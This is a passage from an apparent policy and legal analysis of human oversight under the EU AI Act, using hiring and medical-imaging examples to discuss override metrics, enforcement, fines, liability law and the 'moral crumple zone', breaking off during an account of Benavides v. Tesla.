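Two recruiters could each review all 14,000 rejections and override 875 of them. The first catches 210 of the 700 wrong rejections and overturns 665 correct ones. The second catches 560 and overturns only 315 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 6.25%, although the second is far better at the job. The rate combines correct and mistaken overrides, so telling the two recruiters apart requires a separate check of which rejections were wrong.

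Extreme override rates and sudden changes in them are more informative. The 2,000 flagged cases include 350 wrong rejections, so a recruiter who never overrides the tool is missing errors. If overrides double in the week after an update, the tool or the screen has changed, and the provider should check both before looking for a problem with the recruiters.

Four seconds is too short to read a CV, but a review time of four minutes does not prove that the recruiter read it, because they may have been away from their desk. A short review can also be legitimate, as when an applicant for a driving job has no driving licence. Averages can hide very short reviews, since a recruiter who spends ten seconds on half the cases and almost six minutes on the other half averages three minutes. The provider should therefore examine the whole distribution of review times and compare similar cases.

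The most useful combination is to decide where to look from the data that is easy to collect, and then measure the detection rate directly, with planted errors or a second reading by someone who cannot see the first decision.

### When measuring overseers becomes surveillance

All these figures describe a person at work as well as a system. The employer needs to know who decided each flagged case, because somebody has to answer for the decision. That does not justify letting a manager rank recruiters by how many seconds they spend on each CV. The AI Act leaves data protection law in force and allows member states and collective agreements to protect workers more strongly, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance.

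The Act also treats some of this measurement as high-risk, because Annex III lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the provider added an AI feature that scored how carefully each recruiter reviews, that feature would probably be high-risk too, and someone would have to oversee it. A count of overrides is probably not an AI system, but it is still personal data when it relates to an identifiable recruiter.

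How the figures are used matters more than how many are collected. Using review times to find out whether the screen is too slow or one recruiter has too many cases supports oversight, but using them to set bonuses undermines it, because recruiters will change how they work to meet the target. A speed target will make them read less, and a three-minute minimum will lead some to leave the CV open while they do something else.

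The provider rarely needs recruiters' names and can work with totals for each employer. If an employer has only two recruiters, however, either one can subtract their own figures from the total to get their colleague's. The employer can keep the names and open an individual's record only for a reason it has announced in advance, such as an applicant's complaint or a poor result in a session with planted errors. Recording recruiters' screens or keystrokes would be much more intrusive and would not show whether they can recognise a wrong rejection, which twenty planted cases would show at least roughly.

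## Fines, inspections and the chance of being caught

The provider of the CV-screening tool assesses its own compliance before sale, so an inspector may be the first outsider to examine the tool's human oversight. Whether this worries the provider depends on how likely an inspection is and how much it could cost.

### How a breach could come to light

Under Article 85, any person, company or association with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. A complaint could therefore come from a trade union or a competitor as well as from a rejected applicant. The authority must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*). The article does not oblige it to investigate each complaint or to send the complainant a decision.

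The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page describes individual complaints as essential to effective enforcement. This seems optimistic for Article 14, because rejected applicants get a letter but know nothing about the review behind it. Under the oversight plan in the hiring example, 586 wrong rejections a year go uncorrected. If one in fifty of those applicants asked for an explanation, and one in ten of those who asked then complained, the authority would receive about one complaint a year.

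Article 86 gives applicants a right to that explanation. The employer, as deployer, must clearly explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that rest on the output of an Annex III system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right does not cover critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A patient whose bleed the head-scan tool missed cannot use this right, because that tool is high-risk under Annex I.

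An explanation can reveal an error in a single decision. An applicant with three years of experience who learns that the tool counted only one has good grounds to complain. But a breach of Article 14 is a flaw in the tool's design, and one misread CV proves little about whether recruiters can generally catch such errors. A union that collected fifty explanations from the same employer would have a much stronger case.

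People inside the two companies know far more, so a whistleblower is probably an authority's most useful source on poor oversight. A product manager may have seen that recruiters spend four seconds per case, and a recruiter knows whether anyone reads the flagged CVs. Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements and the protection of people who make them. The directive prohibits retaliation and requires the authority to give the whistleblower feedback, normally within three months, which is more than Article 85 offers an applicant.

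Incident reports are a less promising way to detect non-compliance. The Commission's draft guidance exempts small-scale breaches of fundamental rights from the reporting duty, and a provider that does not look for wrong rejections will find none to report.

Authorities can also inspect without waiting for a complaint. They can choose from the Annex III systems listed in the EU database of high-risk AI systems.

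### What an authority may demand and order

Which authority is responsible depends on the system. The authority that already supervises medical devices is normally responsible for the head-scan tool, and the financial supervisor is normally responsible for a bank's credit-scoring system. Each member state decides which authority supervises the CV-screening tool. Since the AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a large AI company sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it.

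A provider must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used for training, validation and testing. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the other material have not settled the question, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The code will seldom matter much for assessing human oversight, because an inspector learns more from the test report, the review screen and a sample of logs.

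General EU market surveillance law also lets authorities inspect without notice and obtain products under a false identity. The AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. An authority could therefore open an account as an ordinary employer, submit invented CVs and see whether letters go out before anyone has reviewed a flagged case. This test would expose a fake override button within a day, but measuring how often recruiters catch errors would require actual recruiters and a few hundred planted errors.

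If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check the system against all the Act's requirements. If it finds a breach, it orders the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page, the provider has at most 15 working days to comply, and the correction must cover every affected system it has supplied in the EU. A provider could not redesign a review screen and test it with 51 recruiters in that time, so it would probably have to switch off automatic rejections or suspend sales while it worked on a better design.

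If the provider does too little, the authority can ban the tool nationally and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other member states must restrict the tool too. For medical devices, equivalent procedures in medical device law apply instead.

Article 82 even lets an authority order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If the harmonised standard on oversight turns out to accept a checklist, a provider could complete it and still have to improve the human oversight of its system, although it would not have committed a breach that justifies a fine.

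### The fine ceiling

Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The maximum fine for breaching Article 16 is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to deployers that breach Article 26. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the *lower* of the two figures. The provider in the hiring example has 20 million euros of turnover, so its maximum fine is 3% of that, or 600,000 euros.

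The AI Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, a new category of companies just above the limit for medium-sized ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, gives their definition as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million. The maximum fine for a company with 500 employees and 150 million euros of turnover fell from 15 million euros to 4.5 million. If the provider in the hiring example had 300 employees, its maximum fine would have fallen from 15 million euros to 600,000.

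The ceiling also rises sharply at the upper edge of the category. If a company with 150 million euros of turnover grew from 749 employees to 750, it would leave the category and its ceiling would rise from 4.5 million euros to 15 million. For companies above that edge, the 3% figure raises the ceiling only once turnover passes 500 million euros.

These are maximum fines. Article 99, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, lists what authorities should consider, including the number of people affected, the damage, negligence or intent, any money the company saved through the breach, whether it reported the problem itself, and the technical and organisational measures it had taken. An honest test report may therefore reduce a fine even if the authority decides that the oversight was ineffective.

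Fines for misleading an authority that has asked for information are capped at 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover, again whichever is lower for small companies. For the provider in the hiring example, the cap is 200,000 euros. A provider that hid a failed oversight test would risk a much smaller fine for misleading the authority than for the bad design, though it could receive both.

The list of breaches that carry fines of up to 15 million euros does not include failing to report a serious incident or refusing an applicant an explanation. Member states have to set their own penalties for these two breaches, so the penalties may differ between countries. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital that builds its own head-scan tool may face no fine in one country and a substantial one in another.

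### When a fine is large enough to deter

A fine deters a provider that thinks only about money if

p × F > C,

where p is the probability of a fine, F is its size and C is the cost of complying. Suppose that designing and testing the oversight properly costs 400,000 euros. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be for three providers, first if the authority imposes the maximum and then if it imposes a tenth of it.

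| Provider's turnover | Fine ceiling | Probability needed at the maximum fine | Probability needed at a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million (hiring example) | €600,000 | 67% | No probability is high enough |
| €150 million (small mid-cap) | €4.5 million | 8.9% | 89% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 0.13% | 1.3% |

The difference arises because the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, while the cost of a good design hardly does. A recruiter needs the same screen whether a large or small company built it. A lower maximum protects small companies from ruin, which is a reasonable aim, but the fine then gives the provider in the hiring example little reason to spend 400,000 euros.

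The required 67% is the chance of a maximum fine over the whole period in which the provider might be caught. If that period is five years and each year's chance is independent, the required chance is 20% a year.

Moreover, the calculation should count only how much compliance reduces the expected fine. "Effective" is vague enough that even a careful provider might be fined. If good oversight reduces the chance of a fine from 30% to 10%, that 20-point reduction is worth at most 120,000 euros to the provider.

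### What the calculation leaves out

A provider that is caught doesn't keep the 400,000 euros it saved, because the authority will also order it to correct the system. It then pays both the fine and the cost of complying. With a maximum fine, these total 1 million euros, which reduces the required probability of being caught from 67% to 40% (400,000 divided by 1 million).

Withdrawal from the market could cost a provider much more than the fine. Suppose the CV-screening tool earns 10 million euros a year and the provider loses 2 million euros in profit from six months without sales. Including the fine, the total loss is 3 million euros, and a 13% chance of being caught is enough to make compliance worthwhile. Even with a fine of only 60,000 euros, a 16% chance would be enough. For a small provider with one main product, the order to stop selling is a far stronger deterrent than the fine.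 It is a weaker deterrent for a company that has many products or can quickly switch off the offending feature.

Lost contracts and damage to reputation also give providers a reason to comply, but their size is hard to predict. An employer may drop a hiring tool after a public finding against it, since the employer also risks fines and claims from applicants. But the AI Act requires only the AI Office to publish its decisions with the companies' names. National authorities must report their fines to the Commission every year, but customers may not hear about them. Until there is a finding, quick human review remains a selling point.

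The calculation also omits compensation to the people harmed, and it assumes that managers decide only by comparing costs. Many will comply because the law requires it, or because they do not want their product to reject good applicants. Others will underestimate the risk because they have never been inspected.

### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In March 2026, the Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

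According to a Future of Life Institute count updated on 17 June 2026, nine member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to supervise notified bodies. Twelve had done so only in part, and six had designated none. Denmark still had no national supervisor in early August, and therefore no way to complain, according to a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to designate an authority.

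A member state can designate an authority that lacks inspectors who can tell a sound oversight test from a poor one. Member states must report their authorities' staff and budgets to the Commission, but no EU-wide total appears to be public. At the EU level, the unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They examine the most advanced models and will not inspect a small company's CV-screening tool.

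The number of inspectors limits the chance of an inspection. Suppose a national authority has five inspectors for high-risk AI systems, each can examine 15 systems a year, and there are 1,500 on the market. Each system would then have a 5% chance of being inspected in a given year. The chance of the maximum fine would be lower, because the inspector might not find a breach or impose the maximum. In the hiring example, that chance would need to be 20% a year for the fine alone to deter the provider. Complaints and tips from insiders would improve the odds of catching breaches by sending inspectors to the worst systems first.

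The authorities still have a year before Article 14 applies to Annex III systems, and they are showing some signs of activity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting on 18 November. It also describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urge EU leaders to enforce the rules for the most advanced models in full and to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves. The argument applies just as well to a hiring tool whose provider has itself assessed the tool's human oversight.

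### What the record of GDPR fines suggests

No authority has yet fined a provider under Article 14, so the best available guide to enforcement is the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR's maximum fine, 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, is higher than the maximum for breaching Article 14. The best-known GDPR fine is the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's data protection authority imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

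Fines of any size are rare. In January 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb calculated from official figures that only about 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. If the provider in the hiring example faced a 1.3% chance of a maximum fine, its expected loss would be 7,800 euros, or about 2% of the cost of complying. At the same chance, the provider with 10 billion euros of turnover would have an expected loss of 3.9 million euros, nearly ten times the cost of complying.

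The comparison has weaknesses. The 1.3% is a share of cases that had already reached an authority, many of them minor complaints. Most breaches never get that far, so the chance that any given breach leads to a fine would be even lower. But the GDPR covers almost every organisation in Europe, whereas high-risk AI systems are far fewer and their providers must keep a technical file ready for inspection. A market surveillance authority could realistically check a meaningful share of these systems.

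Complaints have a stronger legal basis under the GDPR than under the AI Act, because data protection authorities must investigate them to an appropriate extent and tell the complainant the outcome. But cross-border GDPR cases usually depend on the authority in the country where the company is based, which has slowed many of them. Under the AI Act, any national authority can act against a dangerous system on its market. The GDPR record suggests that the AI Act will lead to a few very large fines, little risk of a fine for most small providers, and wide differences between countries.

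### Systems already on the market

A provider can also lawfully avoid Article 14 by putting its system on the market before a cut-off date, because Article 111(2) exempts such systems unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus moved that date from 2 August 2026 to the day the duties start, which is 2 December 2027 for the CV-screening tool.

According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, in the text from the Future of Life Institute, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The provider of the CV-screening tool could therefore sign up its first customer in November 2027 and sell the same version to a hundred others in 2029. The exemption covers operators in general, so those employers would not have the duties in Article 26 either. The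 bans on certain AI practices would still apply to them, as would data protection and discrimination law.

This gives providers a bad incentive to rush to launch before the oversight is ready, and then to leave a flawed design alone. Suppose the provider learns in 2028 that its tool scores career breaks too low. If correcting this counts as a significant change, the provider must also pay the full 400,000 euros of compliance costs, so doing nothing is cheapest. What counts as significant is uncertain. A recital to the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", so a provider could make small repairs without triggering those costs, but probably could not switch to a new model.

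In practice, the exemption may not last long for software. Competitors will release better models, and a tool left unchanged since 2027 will soon look outdated. Careful buyers can also insist on a system that complies. The exemption is more useful to makers of hardware and specialised systems that change slowly.

The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If the provider also sells its tool to city councils, the version it sells them must comply by then. Keeping a separate, non-compliant version for private employers may cost more than it saves.

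### The case for and against the postponement

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because, according to its recitals, standards, common specifications, other guidance and the national authorities were late. Starting on time would therefore have made compliance much more expensive and led countries to interpret the same rules differently. This has largely proved right, since the oversight standard is still a draft. A provider that redesigned its review screen for August 2026 would have had to guess what "effective" meant, and in many countries it would have had no national authority to consult.

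However, harmonised standards are voluntary, and much of Article 14 is clear without them, such as that a stop button should work or that a rejection letter should not go out before the review. The delay also harms the people whom oversight protects. The plan in the hiring example would correct about 114 wrong rejections a year at one employer, so if the employer waits for the law, a delay of 16 months leaves about 152 more applicants without a correction. Companies that prepared for the original date have already spent money on compliance that their competitors can put off. Because member states and standards bodies missed their deadlines and gained more time, providers may doubt that the new dates will hold.

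On balance, a delay was defensible, because a duty that authorities cannot check and providers cannot interpret would mostly have produced paperwork. Moving the cut-off in Article 111 as well is much harder to defend. Legislators could have kept it at 2 August 2026 and still given providers until December 2027 to comply. Because they moved it, every Annex III system launched in the 16 months between those dates may be exempt from Article 14 for as long as its design stays the same, even though its provider knew the rules were coming.

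## Who pays for harm when the overseer misses an error

Fines under the AI Act go to the state, and the Act gives no claim for damages to the patient whose bleed the head-scan tool missed or to the applicant whom the CV-screening tool wrongly rejected. Recital 9 leaves existing rights to compensation as they are, so victims have to rely on other law. Which law applies depends mainly on the kind of harm, and the patient is in a much better position than the applicant.

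### What the Product Liability Directive covers

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU has had such rules since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, settles this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computers or in the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

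The directive covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text and the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* used the word "after" instead of "from", but a later correction made the start date one day earlier, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but an update that substantially modifies an older tool can bring it under the new rules because it then counts as a new product.

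Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

The manufacturer must compensate for all financial losses that follow from such damage, including lost income, with no upper limit. It must also pay for pain and suffering where national law provides for this. The directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not give rise to a claim either.

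### Which member states are ready

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Most were far from ready when Reed Smith surveyed them in late summer.

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
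| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill in parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). At least four states therefore have their laws in place, and probably a few more do, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were close to having theirs in place.

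In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot sue a manufacturer directly under the directive, because a directive alone does not create duties between private parties. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Until Austria adopts its law, an injured patient there will have a slower and less certain claim than one in Germany.

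### An injured patient's claim

Suppose a hospital buys the head-scan tool in 2027. A patient comes in after a fall, the tool misses a bleed, and the unflagged scan waits behind less urgent cases. The radiologist, who has come to trust the tool, reads the scan too quickly and also misses the bleed. The patient survives with a permanent disability. A claim against the manufacturer would involve five steps.

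1. **Damage.** The patient proves the injury and the resulting losses, such as the cost of care. They have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

2. **Evidence.** The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as an expert's opinion that the bleed is visible on the stored scan. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This could include oversight tests, complaints about similar misses and logs. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them, and can require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form.

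3. **Defect.** The patient shows that the tool lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed is weak evidence, because no tool finds them all. A design that sends unflagged scans to the back of the queue with no time limit is much stronger evidence. A warning in the manual does not make an unsafe design safe.

4. **Causation.** The patient shows that the defect caused the injury, which here means that faster treatment would have prevented at least part of the disability.

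5. **Defences.** The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving, for example, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Its own ignorance is no defence. It also cannot argue that the defect arose after sale if the cause was an update under its control. National laws differ on the state-of-knowledge defence, which Reed Smith expects Finland to continue to exclude.

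A patient would often find it too hard to prove a defect and causation, so the directive adds presumptions that the manufacturer can try to disprove. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the patient has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury.

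A further presumption helps when the case is so complex that, even after disclosure, the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving it. The patient then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. If immediate surgery prevents the disability in 60% of comparable patients, that may well be enough to make the link "likely", although it would not satisfy a court that requires near certainty. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works to use this presumption.

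Disclosure covers only evidence that the manufacturer already has. If the manufacturer never measured how often radiologists catch the tool's errors, it has no results to hand over, and the court does not presume a defect for that reason alone. Missing logs are riskier for the manufacturer, because the directive's recitals treat a product that cannot record legally required information as breaching safety rules, which leads to a presumption of defect.

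### Whether a breach of Article 14 proves a defect

Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be one of the mandatory safety requirements that can trigger a presumption of defect, because it is a binding requirement for the product and its second paragraph lists preventing risks to health as an aim of oversight. If the patient shows that the tool's design did not allow radiologists to oversee it effectively, the court should presume that the tool was defective. No court has decided this yet.

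The patient would find it harder to prove the breach than to invoke the rule, because one missed error is weak evidence about the design. A screen that displays "no bleeding" for a scan the tool never analysed would be a fairly clear breach, but a detection rate of 40% would not be, as long as nobody has defined "effective". If the manufacturer followed a harmonised standard on oversight, the patient would probably also have to rebut the presumption that the tool complies.

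A market surveillance authority's finding against the tool would be useful evidence, but under the directive's recitals, a recall or similar intervention does not by itself create a presumption that the tool is defective. A breach of Article 26 by the hospital, such as giving the radiologist far too many scans, does not create one either, because that article regulates how the hospital uses the tool, not the tool itself.

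A court that finds a breach must still decide whether it caused the injury. If the tool had no working stop function, but no radiologist would have used one that day, the breach did not cause the injury.

Article 14 will not apply to the head-scan tool until 2 August 2028, so a breach of it cannot trigger the presumption before then. The patient can instead rely on the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user errors caused by a device's ergonomics or working environment, and to consider users' training and experience. A screen that leads tired radiologists to treat a missing flag as an all-clear may breach these rules. Someone injured by an Annex III system, such as software that ranks emergency calls, may have no comparable rule to rely on before December 2027.

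A court can also find a defect without any presumption, by considering what safety the public is entitled to expect. It takes into account both the date of sale and the date when the manufacturer's control of the tool ended. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. According to the official reasons for the German bill, published by the Bundestag, a manufacturer that keeps control must therefore keep up with science and technology and, where necessary, repair defects that become discoverable later.

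Even if a tool escapes Article 14 because it was already on the market, a court could still find in 2030 that it was not as safe as the public was entitled to expect. The patient would have to prove more than that a competitor sells a better product, because the directive does not accept that as sufficient evidence of a defect.

### What a rejected applicant can claim

A wrongly rejected applicant has lost the chance of a job, which is pure economic loss and not covered by the Product Liability Directive. The directive does cover medically recognised depression, but an applicant who developed it would still have to show that the CV-screening tool was unsafe in the directive's sense and that the rejection caused the illness, which few could do.

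Discrimination law is more useful. EU directives prohibit discrimination in recruitment based on sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. An applicant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice held that compensation for sex discrimination in hiring may not depend on the employer's fault. The employer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it trusted the tool or that its recruiter missed the error.

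In the hiring example, women with career breaks could claim indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The compensation may be modest. German law, for example, limits it to three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, and the court accepted such a ceiling in *Draehmpaehl*. An applicant who would have been hired can claim more, but it is difficult to prove who would have been hired when dozens of people applied.

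Many wrong rejections are unrelated to a protected characteristic. Suppose half of the 586 errors that remain uncorrected each year concern career breaks, and the other half concern two-column CVs that the tool misread. The 293 people with two-column CVs have lost just as much as those with career breaks, but they have no claim under discrimination law.

Rejected applicants may have a claim under data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial harm from a breach. The main defendant is again the employer, which decides why and how to process applicants' data. The employer could breach the GDPR by letting the tool reject people without a genuine human decision where Article 22 requires one. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must have suffered actual damage from the breach, though the damage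 need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. A provider that only processes data for the employer is liable only if it broke the GDPR's specific rules for processors or disregarded the employer's lawful instructions.

### National fault law and the directive that the Commission withdrew

An applicant who wants compensation from the provider usually has to rely on national fault law, which normally requires proof that the provider failed to take proper care and that this failure caused the loss. Countries differ on which losses count. French law in principle compensates any damage that results from fault, and French courts can award a share of the value of a lost chance. The main rule of German tort law covers harm to interests such as life, health and property, but not purely financial loss. German courts can also award damages for breach of a law that protects individuals, but it is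 unsettled whether Article 14 is such a law. A rejected applicant may therefore have a claim against the provider in France but not in Germany.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that may have caused damage, and could have presumed a breach of duty by those that refused. If a claimant proved certain breaches, courts would also have presumed that the breach led to the system's output. The listed breaches included, for providers, a design that did not allow effective human oversight under Article 14 and, for deployers, failing to use or monitor the system according to the instructions.

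This would have helped the applicant in Lyon more than the injured patient, because the proposal covered any damage national law recognised. If the Lyon applicant proved that the provider had made effective oversight impossible, she would not have had to prove how this led to her low score. But she would still have had to show that the score caused her a loss. The applicant in Leipzig would have gained little, since the proposal did not change which losses German law compensates.

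According to its fifteenth recital, the proposal did not need to cover cases in which a person made the decision and the AI system only gave information or advice that the person took into account. In the hiring example, it could have covered the 11,000 rejections that nobody reads, but probably not the 3,000 that a recruiter reviews. If a recruiter reviewed a rejection and wrongly approved it, the applicant would have had to prove her case under the ordinary rules.

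The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes it as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that there is no successor.

In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. Kokalari's answer does not solve the applicant's problem, because the AI Act does not compensate her. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would not either, because that text left out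 most decisions in which a recruiter took part.

### What the overseer's mistake changes

In the hospital, the radiologist also missed the bleed. If the tool was defective, this does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive keeps the manufacturer fully liable even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. A patient with losses of 500,000 euros could then claim the whole sum from the manufacturer. The patient may also have a negligence claim against the hospital, but cannot be compensated twice for the same loss.

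The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to argue that the tool was not defective and that the radiologist alone caused the injury. However, the court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the recitals, includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. The mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, helps the patient because it makes it hard for a manufacturer to claim that such a mistake was unforeseeable.

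The result may differ when the victim is also the overseer. For example, some insulin pumps rely on the patient to respond to an alarm. If the patient carelessly ignores it, the court may reduce or refuse compensation. But sleeping through a quiet alarm is not obviously careless, and the alarm's low volume may itself be the defect.

#### Recourse between companies

After paying the patient, the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from others. The directive provides for such claims among companies that are liable under it, such as the manufacturer and the supplier of a defective component. National law determines whether the hospital must contribute. The Bundestag document explains that, under the German rules for companies that share product liability, each company's share depends on the circumstances, especially on who mainly caused the damage. If a court took the same approach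 to the hospital and attributed 40% of the damage to its staffing, the manufacturer would recover 200,000 of the 500,000 euros.

The instructions for use could decide a dispute between a manufacturer and a hospital over who pays for a missed error. If the instructions specified how many scans a radiologist can safely read in an hour, the manufacturer can show that the hospital exceeded the limit. Vague instructions give the manufacturer much less to rely on.

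Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem with AI agents, in which responsibility is spread across the companies that develop and deploy them. Joint liability partly protects an injured patient from this problem. If the head-scan tool failed because of a defective image model from another company, the patient can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

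#### What contracts can change

No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the patient under the directive, but companies can shift the cost among themselves. A hospital could agree to reimburse the manufacturer if a scan goes unread for more than 30 minutes, and the manufacturer could agree to pay if the tool fails to forward a scan. The manufacturer might prefer a clause that makes the hospital responsible for every error a radiologist misses. In some countries, including Germany, courts can refuse to apply unfair standard terms even between businesses.

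A manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can also agree not to seek recourse from that company. The agreement does not affect the patient's claim, because the manufacturer of the whole product remains liable.

Contracts matter even more in the hiring example, because applicants mostly claim against the employer. Suppose the employer pays 9,000 euros each to 20 women because the tool scored their career breaks too low, 180,000 euros in total. If its contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, 15,000 euros, the employer bears the other 165,000 even though the provider designed the tool. An employer should check the liability cap before it buys the tool, and ask the provider to guarantee the oversight functions it advertises. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts will settle whether human oversight is real, if anything does.

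### The moral crumple zone

The public may blame someone other than whoever pays the compensation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one version of this problem a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

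One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Many accounts blamed the operators, who did not realise that a valve was stuck open. A light on their control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A radiologist who sees "no bleeding" next to a scan that the tool never analysed would be in a similar position.

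Two American car accidents allow a closer test of the idea. They did not involve EU law, but they show how courts and investigators treated a person who was supposed to supervise a machine.

#### The Uber test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down at the time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

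The board found that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez failing to watch the road because she was distracted by her mobile phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address their automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

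The criminal case fits Elish's idea well, because the only person convicted, Vasquez, had the least influence over the design. She still bore some blame, since watching the road was her job. The civil side does not fit, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.

#### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

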